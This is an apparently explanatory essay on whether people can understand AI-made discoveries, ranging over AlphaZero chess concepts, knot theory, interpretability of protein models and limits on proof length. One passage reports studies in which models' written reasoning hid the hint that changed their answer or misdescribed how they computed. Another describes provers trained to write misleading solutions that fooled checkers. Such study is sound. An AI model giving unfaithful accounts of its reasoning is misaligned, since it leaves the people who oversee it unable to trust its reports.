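The fullest test used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible future moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that the network had developed many of the ideas human players use, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for ideas that human players don't have.

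For each chess position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, z, called activations. In one of the layers the researchers studied, this list has 16,384 numbers. They assumed that a chess idea corresponds to another list of the same length, v. Multiplying each number in v by the matching number in z and adding up the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the idea is present.

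To find v without knowing what the idea was, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a v that gives the chosen line the higher score at every step:

v·z⁺ > v·z⁻

Here z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from a worse one. Suppose there were only three activations, (4, 2, 7) for the chosen line and (1, 2, 9) for the other. Then v = (1, 0, 0) would work, because it gives the chosen line a score of 4 and the other a score of 1. Many other lists would work too, so the researchers took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. They also ran the comparison in reverse to find things that AlphaZero avoided.

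To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where two versions of it, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidate ideas twice. First, they tried to teach each idea to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating it. They trained this version on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared it with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

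The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match. That removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. (An idea that grandmasters know but rarely play could also pass.)

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the ideas. Each worked on a different set of three or four. They first attempted four puzzles for each idea, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same ideas. They received no name or description for any idea. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

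| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king, which justifies the seemingly wasteful detour. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, but the same sacrifice would lose if Black hadn't pushed the pawn.

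The four players' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea. The paper reports a standard error (a measure of how much the average could vary by chance) of 0.12. That looks too small, because those counts imply at least 0.3 if each idea is one observation. The gain would still be more than twice the error, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

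A bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had made that comparison for their AI student. The players may only have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely in players who routinely look for such moves. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair.

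The grandmasters may also have learned to use the ideas without being able to explain them. The researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for one idea had in common. They describe another roughly as manoeuvring pieces dynamically across the whole board, which is too vague to help a club player much.

It is also unclear how much looking inside the network contributed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human players of the board game Go improved after DeepMind's AlphaGo, an earlier program, introduced unconventional strategies. They learned by studying its moves. Schut's grandmasters also learned by studying moves, and the work inside the network served to choose and group the examples. This may help a player with limited time, but nobody has compared it with giving a grandmaster a good selection of AlphaZero's games.

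A familiar idea found inside a network may still differ slightly from the human version. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a method for detecting human ideas in another chess model's activations. The method recognised knight outposts, squares from which a knight is hard to dislodge, with 84 per cent accuracy in ordinary chess, but only 72 per cent in Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order. A person who knows what an outpost is should be less affected by the starting position.

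### A clue about knots

In knot theory, mathematicians used a network to find which part of a problem to focus on. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians can describe it by its signature, a whole number that comes from algebra, or by the geometry of the space around it. For most knots, that space has a natural curved shape with a definite volume. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, 2021) suspected that these two kinds of description were connected, but didn't know how.

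They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric measurements. On knots it had not seen, it was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a baseline that ignored the geometry. To find out which measurements mattered, they calculated a score for each one, called its saliency:

r_i = average of |∂L/∂x_i| over all the knots

where L is a measure of the network's error and x_i is the measurement. The score is high if a small change in the measurement has a large effect on the error. Three measurements stood out.

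All three describe a tube around the knot. If you cut the surface of the tube open and lay it flat, you get a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, runs around it. The mathematicians treated the sides as complex numbers and combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ)

Re means the real part. The slope is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle and moves away from zero as it leans. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a slope of −18.6, which is fairly close to −16, twice the knot's signature of −8. A straight line based on the slope alone also predicted the signature 78 per cent of the time, so the slope seemed to contain everything the network had found.

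The mathematicians then guessed that the gap between the slope and twice the signature, σ, could never be much larger than the volume. Several large sets of knots supported this. But when they built about 36,000 knots specifically to break the rule, some of them did. Their revised version is

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / inj³

where c is a fixed number and inj measures, roughly, how narrow the space around the knot gets. They proved this by constructing a suitable surface with the knot as its edge. The proof doesn't use the network at all.

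People can therefore understand the theorem as well as any other in the field, although the network is still opaque. Buzzard (2025), in *Mathematical reasoning and the computer*, notes that nobody could make sense of the function it had learned in human terms. Knowing which measurements mattered was enough. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* notes that saliency is inferred indirectly from how a model behaves and does not reveal the mathematical structure itself.

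In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis says he thinks the network got too much credit. He points out that it only picked three measurements out of about twelve, which ordinary statistics could probably have done. *KAN* (2024) partly supports him. It reports that a tiny network with a single intermediate unit identified the same key measurements and predicted the signature with 81.6 per cent accuracy. The original network had about 200,000 adjustable numbers, more than the task required.

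Davis concedes that the neural network did more in the team's other example, the combinatorial invariance conjecture from the 1980s. Two ways of rearranging a list determine both a short polynomial and a web of points and links, sometimes with hundreds of thousands of points. According to the conjecture, the shape of the web alone determines the polynomial. The network learned to predict the polynomial quite well, and the parts of the web it relied on contained surprisingly many links of one kind.

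This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting the web into a hypercube (a cube with any number of dimensions) and a smaller web of the original type. They proved a formula for computing the polynomial from the two pieces. But they needed slightly more information than the shape of the web to choose the split. If the formula works for every split of this kind, the conjecture is true. The formula worked in all of the roughly three million cases they checked.

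Other mathematicians took up the idea. In May 2026, *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* still called it a very promising approach. *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (Caselli and Marietti, 2026) reports that in October one of OpenAI's manuscripts claimed to prove the whole conjecture, but leaves open whether the proof is right. Even if it is wrong, people had by then spent nearly five years extending an idea that a network had helped them find, which is strong evidence that they understood it.

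### From a network to a formula

In symbolic regression, a program tries combinations of simple operations, such as adding, multiplying and taking powers, to find a short formula that fits a set of data. The program Eureqa did this with raw data, but newer methods often train a neural network first and then fit formulas to its parts. *Explainable AI* (2026) argues that trained networks contain rich representations of physical phenomena, which might reveal new principles if people could extract them.

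Pablo Lemos and colleagues tried this on the solar system in 2022. They trained a network on 30 years of data about the motion of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. One part of the network calculated a force between each pair of bodies, and the rest turned the forces into accelerations. When they fitted a formula to the force part, they got Newton's law of gravity:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

The method also worked out the masses without being given them. But the researchers had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that the law is the same in every place and direction. They also knew what the answer should be. Scientists looking for an unknown law would have to decide what to build in without that knowledge.

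They would also have to choose between formulas that fit about equally well. For x between 0 and 1, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 1 per cent. At x = 3, sin x is 0.14 and x − x³/6 is −1.5. Someone with data only from the narrow range might choose either formula, and their predictions outside that range would be very different depending on the choice.

In an earlier project, in 2020, Miles Cranmer and colleagues produced a new formula that estimates the density of dark matter at a given place from the masses and distances of nearby clumps. The formula was more accurate than the network it came from when tested on a type of data left out of the training. This suggests the formula kept the general pattern and dropped some of what was peculiar to the training data.

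Even so, people can have a short, accurate formula without knowing why it holds. Johann Balmer found a simple formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen in 1885, and physicists used it for 28 years before Niels Bohr explained it. Symbolic regression can likewise give people a formula without an explanation. The dark-matter formula, for example, has several fitted constants, and nobody has derived it from a theory of gravity.

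### Features in models of proteins and DNA

Models trained on biological data usually represent too many things for one short formula to describe. A protein language model, for example, learns by guessing missing amino acids in millions of proteins, and a single unit in it may respond to several unrelated things. Examining the units one by one therefore reveals little.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the activations x as a sum

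x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f gives its strength. Training penalises the autoencoder for poor matches and for using many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one protein. Researchers then collect the proteins for which a feature is strongest and try to work out what they have in common.

In work published in 2025, Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford applied this method to ESM-2, a protein model from Meta. They found up to 2,548 features in a single layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the places where proteins bind other molecules, compared with up to 46 of the model's own units. One feature responded to a short motif that was missing from a protein's database entry, and a second database confirmed that the protein contained it.

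Researchers found that Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has an internal feature that responds to viral DNA hidden in bacterial genomes. It also responds to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store in their CRISPR systems. The two look different in a genome, so the feature seems to track where the DNA came from.

These tests are encouraging, but both teams compared features with what biologists already knew, and neither ran a new laboratory experiment to confirm what a feature meant. A feature that matches nothing in the databases could be a discovery or noise, and researchers can't tell which from this kind of comparison. They can turn a feature up and see how the model's output changes, but that only shows what the feature does in the model. They would have to make the proteins to learn whether real ones behave the same way.

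Some of the features that sparse autoencoders find may be noise. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same language model, changing only the random starting point, and in one case found that just 30 per cent of the features were shared. The same year Thomas Heap and colleagues found that features from a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, looked about as interpretable as those from a trained model. Features from biological models may be more reliable, but a plausible label is not enough to show that they are.

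A finding announced in January 2026 is closer to a new discovery. Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Prima Mente, which builds models for brain disease, looked inside a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. As with the knots, this pointed to the inputs that mattered. They found that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, and that a simpler test based on those lengths also worked on a separate group of patients. But the way a clinic handles blood can also affect fragment length, and models have often succeeded by detecting differences between clinics instead of disease. Larger studies, with all samples handled the same way, would have to rule this out.

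### Asking the model to explain itself

A language model can also write an explanation of its answer, and most people now use that instead of looking inside the model. When researchers have compared such explanations with what happened inside, the two have not always matched.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the approximate sum, while another determined that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The model had learned to add during training, but its explanation probably came from explanations that people wrote.

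Another Anthropic team gave models questions with a hint about the answer and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a fluent account of a discovery may be a rationalisation after the fact, and says such an account should be tied to the evidence or reasoning that produced the conclusion.

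Whether a model's explanation matches what it actually did matters more for some results than for others. Carrying the 1 explains why 36 + 59 = 95, even if the model did something else. Likewise, an AI-written exposition of the Riemann proof could be useful even if it left out how Claude came up with the idea. But if a model predicts that a patient is at low risk, and its past record is the only reason to believe the prediction, a made-up explanation could hide that it relied on something like the asthma rule.

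Language models can also explain the skills of human experts. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes models that inferred the knowledge behind experts' behavior and put it in writing. These explanations improved decisions and narrowed the gap between novices and experts, and they worked better than the experts' own. People often can't explain how they do things, so a model's poor account of its own methods is less unusual than it seems.

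### Explanations that a weaker reader can check

Developers can train a model to write explanations that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school-level maths problems. They had noticed that when they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow. People checking these solutions under time pressure made nearly twice as many mistakes as with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

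Researchers trained a strong model, the prover, against a much weaker one, the verifier. The prover had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept in some rounds, and wrong solutions that would fool it in others. The verifier then learned from its mistakes. Over several rounds, the correct solutions became easier for people to check too, although no people were involved in the training. But people also got worse at spotting errors in the deliberately misleading solutions.

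The prover trained to write clearly solved fewer problems than a model trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers called a "legibility tax". It might be possible to avoid this loss by having one model find the solution and training another to rewrite it, much as Lei and Ren rewrote the Navier–Stokes proof by hand.

The experiment measured verification, so it doesn't show whether the clearer solutions taught readers how to solve the next problem. The researchers also used the known answers to school problems in training, and they would not have such answers for an open question.

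### When an explanation only feels like one

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may think they are considering every possible hypothesis rather than only those that suit their tools. And they may think a tool is neutral when its output reflects a point of view that came from its data and its makers.

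Psychologists had already measured the first illusion with everyday objects. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how these things work. A clear explanation from an AI system could easily produce the same overconfidence, because the reader never has to write one.

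Researchers can check whether people have learned a machine's concept by testing them on cases they have not seen. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes showing people new chess positions after a model has taught them an idea, and asking whether the idea is present. Someone could pass that test by rote. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* sets a test that would be hard to pass that way, which is whether scientists taught by an AI system can solve problems or design experiments that they couldn't before.

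Asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for testing them. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal showed people several kinds of explanation for a model's decisions, then asked them to predict what it would do with new inputs. Most of the explanations made no clear difference, and people's ratings did not predict which ones helped. Explanations can even do harm if they are too complicated. In 2021 Lun Ai, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues taught people a simple game using rules that a machine had learned. People played better than those who had taught themselves when the rules were simple enough, but worse when the rules were too complicated.

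Schut's grandmasters passed a small version of the easier test. The knot theorists' failure was particularly useful. Their first conjecture was simple, made geometric sense and fitted all the data they had collected, so they could have stopped there, believing they understood the connection. They discovered that they didn't understand it when they built the knots most likely to disprove the conjecture. Researchers have not tested most features in biological models this way.

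Testing predictions does little about the second illusion, because a scientist can predict every new case correctly while asking only the questions her tools allow. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where people can generate many examples and the pattern shows up in cases they can calculate. A mathematician who relied on it could keep finding theorems for years without noticing that she had stopped thinking about problems where it doesn't work.

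## Could some results lie beyond human understanding for good?

Some results might lie beyond human understanding for good, but nobody has shown this of any particular result, and it would be very hard to show. Philosophers who believe in a permanent limit usually compare people with animals, whose minds plainly have limits. Logicians have proved that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. Neither argument settles whether people can ever understand the results they care about.

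### Problems a mind cannot solve

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), calls this kind of limit cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand the theory. A monkey may understand things that a rat can't, but it presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, as people can, even though electrons exist. McGinn sees no reason to think that people are the first animals without such limits.

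He adds that a mind may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If a creature could form ideas only by copying what it had perceived, it could wonder why solid things hold together, but it could never find the answer because it could not form the idea of an atom. McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain must explain it, but we may be unable to form the concept of that property, just as five-year-olds cannot understand relativity. The comparison fits his argument poorly, because some five-year-olds do come to understand relativity when they are older.

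The linguist Noam Chomsky (2009), in *The Mysteries of Nature*, treats limits on human understanding as a fact of biology. Rats can't learn a maze in which the correct turns depend on prime numbers, and some problems may defeat people in the same way. He considers such limits fortunate. The genetic instructions a fertilised egg needs to become a bird also prevent it from becoming a fish. Likewise, a mind that is good at finding theories has to favour some hypotheses and overlook others. On his view, science succeeds where the ideas people can form happen to match the world.

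That is plausible, but it doesn't tell us where the limits are, and people who have tried to locate them have a poor record. Chomsky himself mentions that the chemist Antoine Lavoisier thought the number and nature of the elements an unsolvable problem, and that August Kekulé doubted whether anyone could ever establish the absolute structure of organic molecules. Chemists have since done both. (The record is a little unfair to pessimists, since no later discovery could confirm that a limit was permanent.)

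Gravity is Chomsky's main example. Newton could calculate its pull, but thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space. According to Chomsky, physicists never solved this problem, but gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. General relativity arguably did better, because in that theory a planet responds to the curvature of space at its own position. But Newton wanted an explanation in terms of bodies pushing on each other, and nobody has found one. So whether people now understand gravity depends on whether they may change their minds about what counts as an explanation, which De Regt's account of understanding allows.

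Some experimental evidence points to limits on one human ability, language. The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* mentions experiments by Moro, also a linguist, on languages that are "impossible" for the brain. In the best known, which he and his colleagues published in 2003, volunteers successfully learned made-up rules of grammar, such as always putting the word for "not" in the same position, regardless of the rest of the sentence. But a brain area that became more active as people mastered the grammar of a real language did not respond this way to the made-up rules. The volunteers had presumably treated those rules as a puzzle.

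If so, a limit on one mental ability need not limit the whole mind. This is a problem for McGinn's later argument for closure, which relies partly on dividing the mind into separate modules. The philosopher Diana Pérez finds that part of the argument inconclusive.

Cognitive closure also does not fit the AI-made proofs of 2026 well. Every step in a Lean proof follows a rule that a person can learn, and every term has a definition that a person can trace back to simpler ones. By contrast, nobody can break calculus into steps that a rat could follow. If one of these proofs is closed to people, they must be unable to understand the whole even though they can understand each part.

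### Teaching calculus to a cat

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), the physicist Matthew Schwartz says he thinks it is short-sighted to expect machines to explain themselves to us. He compares it to expecting us to teach calculus to a cat. In response to the old saying that you understand an idea only if you can explain it to a child, he points out that a child and a Nobel laureate have the same mental capacity by evolutionary standards. He thinks the gap between people and future machines will be more like the gap between species.

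By Schwartz's figures, a human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, a cat's has about 10 trillion and a honeybee's about 1 billion. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, had 540 billion adjustable numbers. Schwartz estimated that such models were growing tenfold every year, whereas our ancestors' brains took 10 million years to triple in size. He expected models to pass 100 trillion by the end of the decade.

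These counts are a poor guide to understanding. PaLM had about a twentieth as many adjustable numbers as a cat has connections, yet a version of it could answer many college-level science questions. The comparison also leaves out language. Unlike a cat, a person who doesn't follow a proof can ask what a word means or read a textbook.

Schwartz has a better argument from his own field. Neural networks recognise top quarks, which are short-lived particles, from their debris more accurately than traditional methods do. Researchers can look for a few meaningful quantities to do the same job, but Schwartz says the network always does better than those quantities alone. He thinks its power lies in that margin, which he expects to grow.

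He may be right about top quarks, but the natural slope of a knot and the formula for dark matter did at least as well as the networks they came from. In those two cases, the network had no advantage left for people to explain.

Schwartz also suggests that physicists value symmetry because it makes the laws of nature simpler for humans, and that machines may use more powerful concepts that we could never grasp. He gives no example, and it is hard to see how he could give one of a concept beyond human understanding. Golubeva (2022) replied in *On interpretability in AI* that she "maximally" disagreed with his essay. The lack of interpretability had drawn her into AI research.

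### Never catching up

People might also fail to understand machine-made science because there is too much of it. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) distinguishes two ways of using machines in science. In the "hybrid scenario", people and machines work together, so the models have to suit both the computer and the human reader. In the "automated scenario", machines do all the science and nobody has to consider a human reader. Humphreys found the automated scenario more interesting but set it aside because he expected the hybrid one to last for some time.

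*More-than-human science*, an essay in the magazine Aeon, suggests that if science were automated, machines might study questions people have no reason to ask and might learn things human brains cannot understand. The second possibility doesn't follow from automation alone, because machines that did all the science could still write textbooks that people understand.

Ted Chiang's short story in *Nature* (2000) imagines what would be left for human scientists to do. It takes the form of a journal editorial, written 25 years after anyone last submitted original research to the journal. "Metahumans", people whose brains were altered before birth, now make all the discoveries and pass them directly from brain to brain. Journals print translations into human language that puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

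So human scientists have become interpreters. Some study the translated papers, and others take apart metahuman devices to learn how they work. The most speculative group observes a particle collider under the Gobi Desert from a distance, using a detector they don't understand either. Critics compare this work to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could already get steel tools from Europeans.

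The interpreters do make progress, though. Experiments have confirmed one scholar's reading of some ten-year-old papers on genetics. People in the story can understand at least some of the results, but only after the metahumans have moved on.

The same thing could happen without any superior minds. If 1,000 papers appear every day and someone can read ten of them, after a year she has 361,350 left to read, although she could have understood any one of them. King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* quotes researchers who warn of "alien science" that people may never catch up with. But people could never catch up and still understand each result eventually, as physicists came to understand Schwarzschild's formula about forty years after he found it.

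### A pencil and enough time

The physicist David Deutsch argues that humans can understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum thread, quotes at length his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond the capacity of our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

Deutsch replies that if our brains are too slow or have too little memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Any other kind of obstacle would mean that part of the world has an explanation only superior beings can grasp, and Deutsch thinks that anyone who accepts this might as well go back to explaining nature by myths about the gods.

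The first half of his reply relies on the mathematician Alan Turing's discovery that one simple kind of machine, given enough time and memory, can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. In *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch told his interviewer, Naval, that aliens might have computers that are faster and have more memory, "but that's it". He argues that a person is universal in a similar way and can explain anything that anyone can.

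In practice, time and memory make a great difference. With a pencil and enough paper, a person could work through every step by which the language model PaLM produces text. But each fragment of a word takes roughly a trillion multiplications and additions. At one operation a second, the first fragment would take about 34,000 years, and the person still wouldn't know why the model produced it.

People in the forum thread raise both difficulties. One says that a finite memory limits the kinds of theory a person can entertain, as well as how much they can remember. Another says that with endless time and paper he could probably compute an enormous number by following instructions, but that this has little to do with understanding the answer.

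Deutsch answers the point about memory in *The Fabric of Reality*, where he argues that understanding depends on having the right theories, not on storing facts. Nobody could memorise every observation of the planets, but many astronomers understand planetary motion because general relativity covers all the observations. A finite memory is enough if the theory that explains the facts fits in it.

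Sometimes there may be no such theory. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to do an irreducible amount of computation. He thinks AI systems can't avoid this any more than people can. In that case a fast machine could compute the outcome sooner, but it would not have an explanation that we lacked.

The second half of Deutsch's reply is weaker, because chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory and there is nothing supernatural about that. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* adds that natural selection designed our brains for reproducing, not for understanding black holes. But natural selection didn't design them for quantum theory either, and some people understand that, so we can't infer the limits of the brain's understanding from its origin.

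### Short theorems with enormous proofs

Mathematicians can ask exactly whether a short explanation exists, because a formal proof has a length. Suppose somebody found a formula, f, that a computer could calculate, such that every provable statement with n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols.

A computer could then decide whether any statement was provable. Given a statement 40 symbols long, it would calculate f(40), write out every string of symbols up to that length, and check whether any was a proof of the statement. If none was, the statement would have no proof of any length. With 50 different symbols and a limit of 1,000, there would be about 10^1,699 strings to check. No real computer could check that many, but the argument still holds because the number is finite.

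In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing independently showed that no program can decide in general what is provable. Turing showed how to turn the question of whether a program stops into a question about whether a certain statement is provable. A program that could decide what is provable could therefore predict whether any other program would stop.

But if you had such a predictor, you could write a program that asks for a prediction about itself and then does the opposite. It would run for ever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs for ever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so no predictor can always be right.

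Therefore, no such formula f can exist, however fast it grows. For 10^n, some provable statement of n symbols has no proof as short as 10^n symbols, and the same is true of any larger formula a computer could calculate. These theorems are short only in comparison with their proofs. The argument doesn't produce an example or establish how long the shortest such theorem is.

Kurt Gödel's methods do produce examples. He had shown in 1931 how to write a statement about whole numbers that in effect refers to itself. One such statement amounts to this:

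*This sentence has no proof with fewer than 10^100 symbols.*

If the sentence had a proof that short, it would be false, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. So if the axioms are sound, the sentence has no proof that short and is therefore true. It does have a longer proof, which checks every string that short and confirms that none of them proves the sentence. That proof would have more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

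Yet the paragraph above explains in a few lines why the sentence is true. The explanation relies on the assumption that the axioms are sound, which the axioms themselves don't include. If you add a suitable version of that assumption as a new axiom, the short explanation becomes a short formal proof. Gödel announced a general result of this kind in 1936. Some proofs become shorter in a suitably stronger system, and no formula that a computer could calculate limits how much shorter they can become.

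The logician Harvey Friedman later found a more natural example involving trees, which here are diagrams of points joined by branches. Imagine a list of trees in which the first has at most 11 points, the second at most 12, and so on. If the list is long enough, some tree must fit inside a later one. This is a special case of a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960.

The usual axioms for whole-number arithmetic are enough to prove Friedman's statement, but the shortest proof has at least as many symbols as a tower of a thousand 2s:

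2^(2^(2^(…)))

A tower of only five 2s is a number with 19,729 digits. But the proof is short if you also allow the axioms about infinite sets that mathematicians use every day.

Stronger axioms never remove the problem completely, because Church and Turing's result applies to any new list of axioms that a computer can check. Some short theorems will still have only enormous proofs. People also need a reason to believe a new axiom. An AI system might propose one that made thousands of proofs short enough to read, but nobody could prove it from the old axioms, so mathematicians would have to decide whether to accept it.

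### Do these limits affect theorems people care about?

Few people outside logic care about sentences that describe their own proofs, and Friedman's theorem about trees has a short proof from ordinary axioms. Nobody has shown that a famous theorem lacks a short proof. Doing so by brute force, even for proofs of up to 1,000 symbols, would mean ruling out those 10^1,699 strings. In 1956 Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann in a letter how much faster than brute force a machine could do this kind of search. His question is closely related to the P versus NP problem, another of the Millennium Prize Problems.

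The four colour theorem is probably the best candidate for a theorem people care about that has no short proof. Fifty years after Appel and Haken proved it, mathematicians still rely on a computer to check hundreds of configurations. Perhaps nobody has found a short proof yet, or perhaps none exists.

So far, the AI-made proofs give less reason for pessimism. Sernau and his colleagues cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 76,000 within days, and Armstrong judged that the Navier–Stokes proof was not beyond human understanding. But these are early results, and they answer questions that people had chosen and worked on for generations, so they are weak evidence about what AI systems would find if they chose the questions themselves.

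The limits that Church, Turing and Gödel found apply to machines too. No AI system will write out a proof with more symbols than the universe has atoms. Machines could go beyond people with proofs that a computer can write but that are too long for a person to learn.

Computers could soon produce proofs of that length. Someone who read a line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would get through about 84 million lines in 40 years. Claude's copies could write that much in about ten weeks if they worked as fast as they did on Fermat's Last Theorem. Much of the code might be unnecessary, as it was in the first version of the Riemann proof, but showing that a proof can't be shortened is harder than shortening it.

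### Understanding shared between people

Those 84 million lines are too many for one reader, but science has long involved more knowledge than one person can hold. The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, who searched more than two million photographs of particle tracks to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

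Hardwig suggested that each author might know the result without having all the evidence, because she has good reason to believe that her colleagues have the rest. The other possibility he saw was that only the group knows it. In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he argued that trust is often more basic than evidence in science. Most of a scientist's evidence comes from other people, and she can rely on it only if they are competent, careful and honest.

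He was writing about knowledge, and understanding is harder to get from other people. If a trustworthy colleague tells you that a theorem is true, you may then know that it is, but you don't come to understand it just because she tells you that she does. A group can be said to understand a result only if its members can together answer questions about all of it, including how the parts fit together.

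Sometimes the parts of a result exist but nobody has put them together. Slate gives the example of one paper showing that A implies B and another showing that B implies C, when no one has read both. This nearly happened in 1984, when Louis de Branges was finishing his proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, a famous problem about functions of complex numbers. He needed an inequality that he couldn't prove, and asked a colleague, Walter Gautschi, to test it on a computer. Gautschi telephoned Richard Askey, an expert on such inequalities, who said that he and George Gasper had proved it in 1976.

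Once somebody connects the two papers in Slate's example, anyone can see that A implies C. A long machine-made proof may be harder to divide among people, because its files may not correspond to ideas. Humphreys thinks that no group, however large, could in practice reproduce or understand all the steps of most computer simulations.

Proofs are more promising, because people can reorganise them into parts that make sense separately, as they did with the Poincaré conjecture. But if a hundred people had simply divided Alpöge's 17 million lines equally and read at the same rate as before, each would have finished their 170,000 lines in about a month, and probably none of them could have told the others what their share of the proof was for.

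## Does it matter if nobody understands a correct result?

It matters a good deal, although people can use a correct result before anyone understands it. Few mathematicians had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so they learned less from the news that it was true than they would have from an explanation. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard said, as Hindustan Times reports. Mathematicians disagree about how much a proof is worth without that explanation, and about whether releasing an unexplained proof makes anyone less likely to find the explanation.

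### How Thurston emptied a field

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the American mathematician William Thurston wrote that the measure of mathematicians' success is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly", and that they are not trying to meet a quota of theorems. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes the passage about success.

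Thurston's early career had shown him what could go wrong. In the 1970s he worked on foliations, which are ways of filling a space with thin layers, like the pages of a closed book. He proved important theorems so quickly that within a few years other people were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because he was "cleaning it out". He thought good problems remained, but his papers were hard to follow for readers without his background, and people also wanted problems that would bring them credit. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent far more time explaining how he thought and left more of the theorems to others, and that subject grew.

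Terence Tao worries that AI companies are now emptying fields in a similar way. He compared Alpöge and Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis to strip-mining, in which "you get all the fruits, but then the landscape is barren afterwards". Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* explains one way this could happen. Mathematicians usually come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so the supply of good problems may shrink if machines settle the old ones instead.

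Thurston's experience suggests that this danger is real, but that it depends on what mathematicians do after a theorem is proved. The Riemann proof has attracted explainers because it is so famous. The hundreds of lesser results that OpenAI released in October may attract few, as Thurston's work on foliations did.

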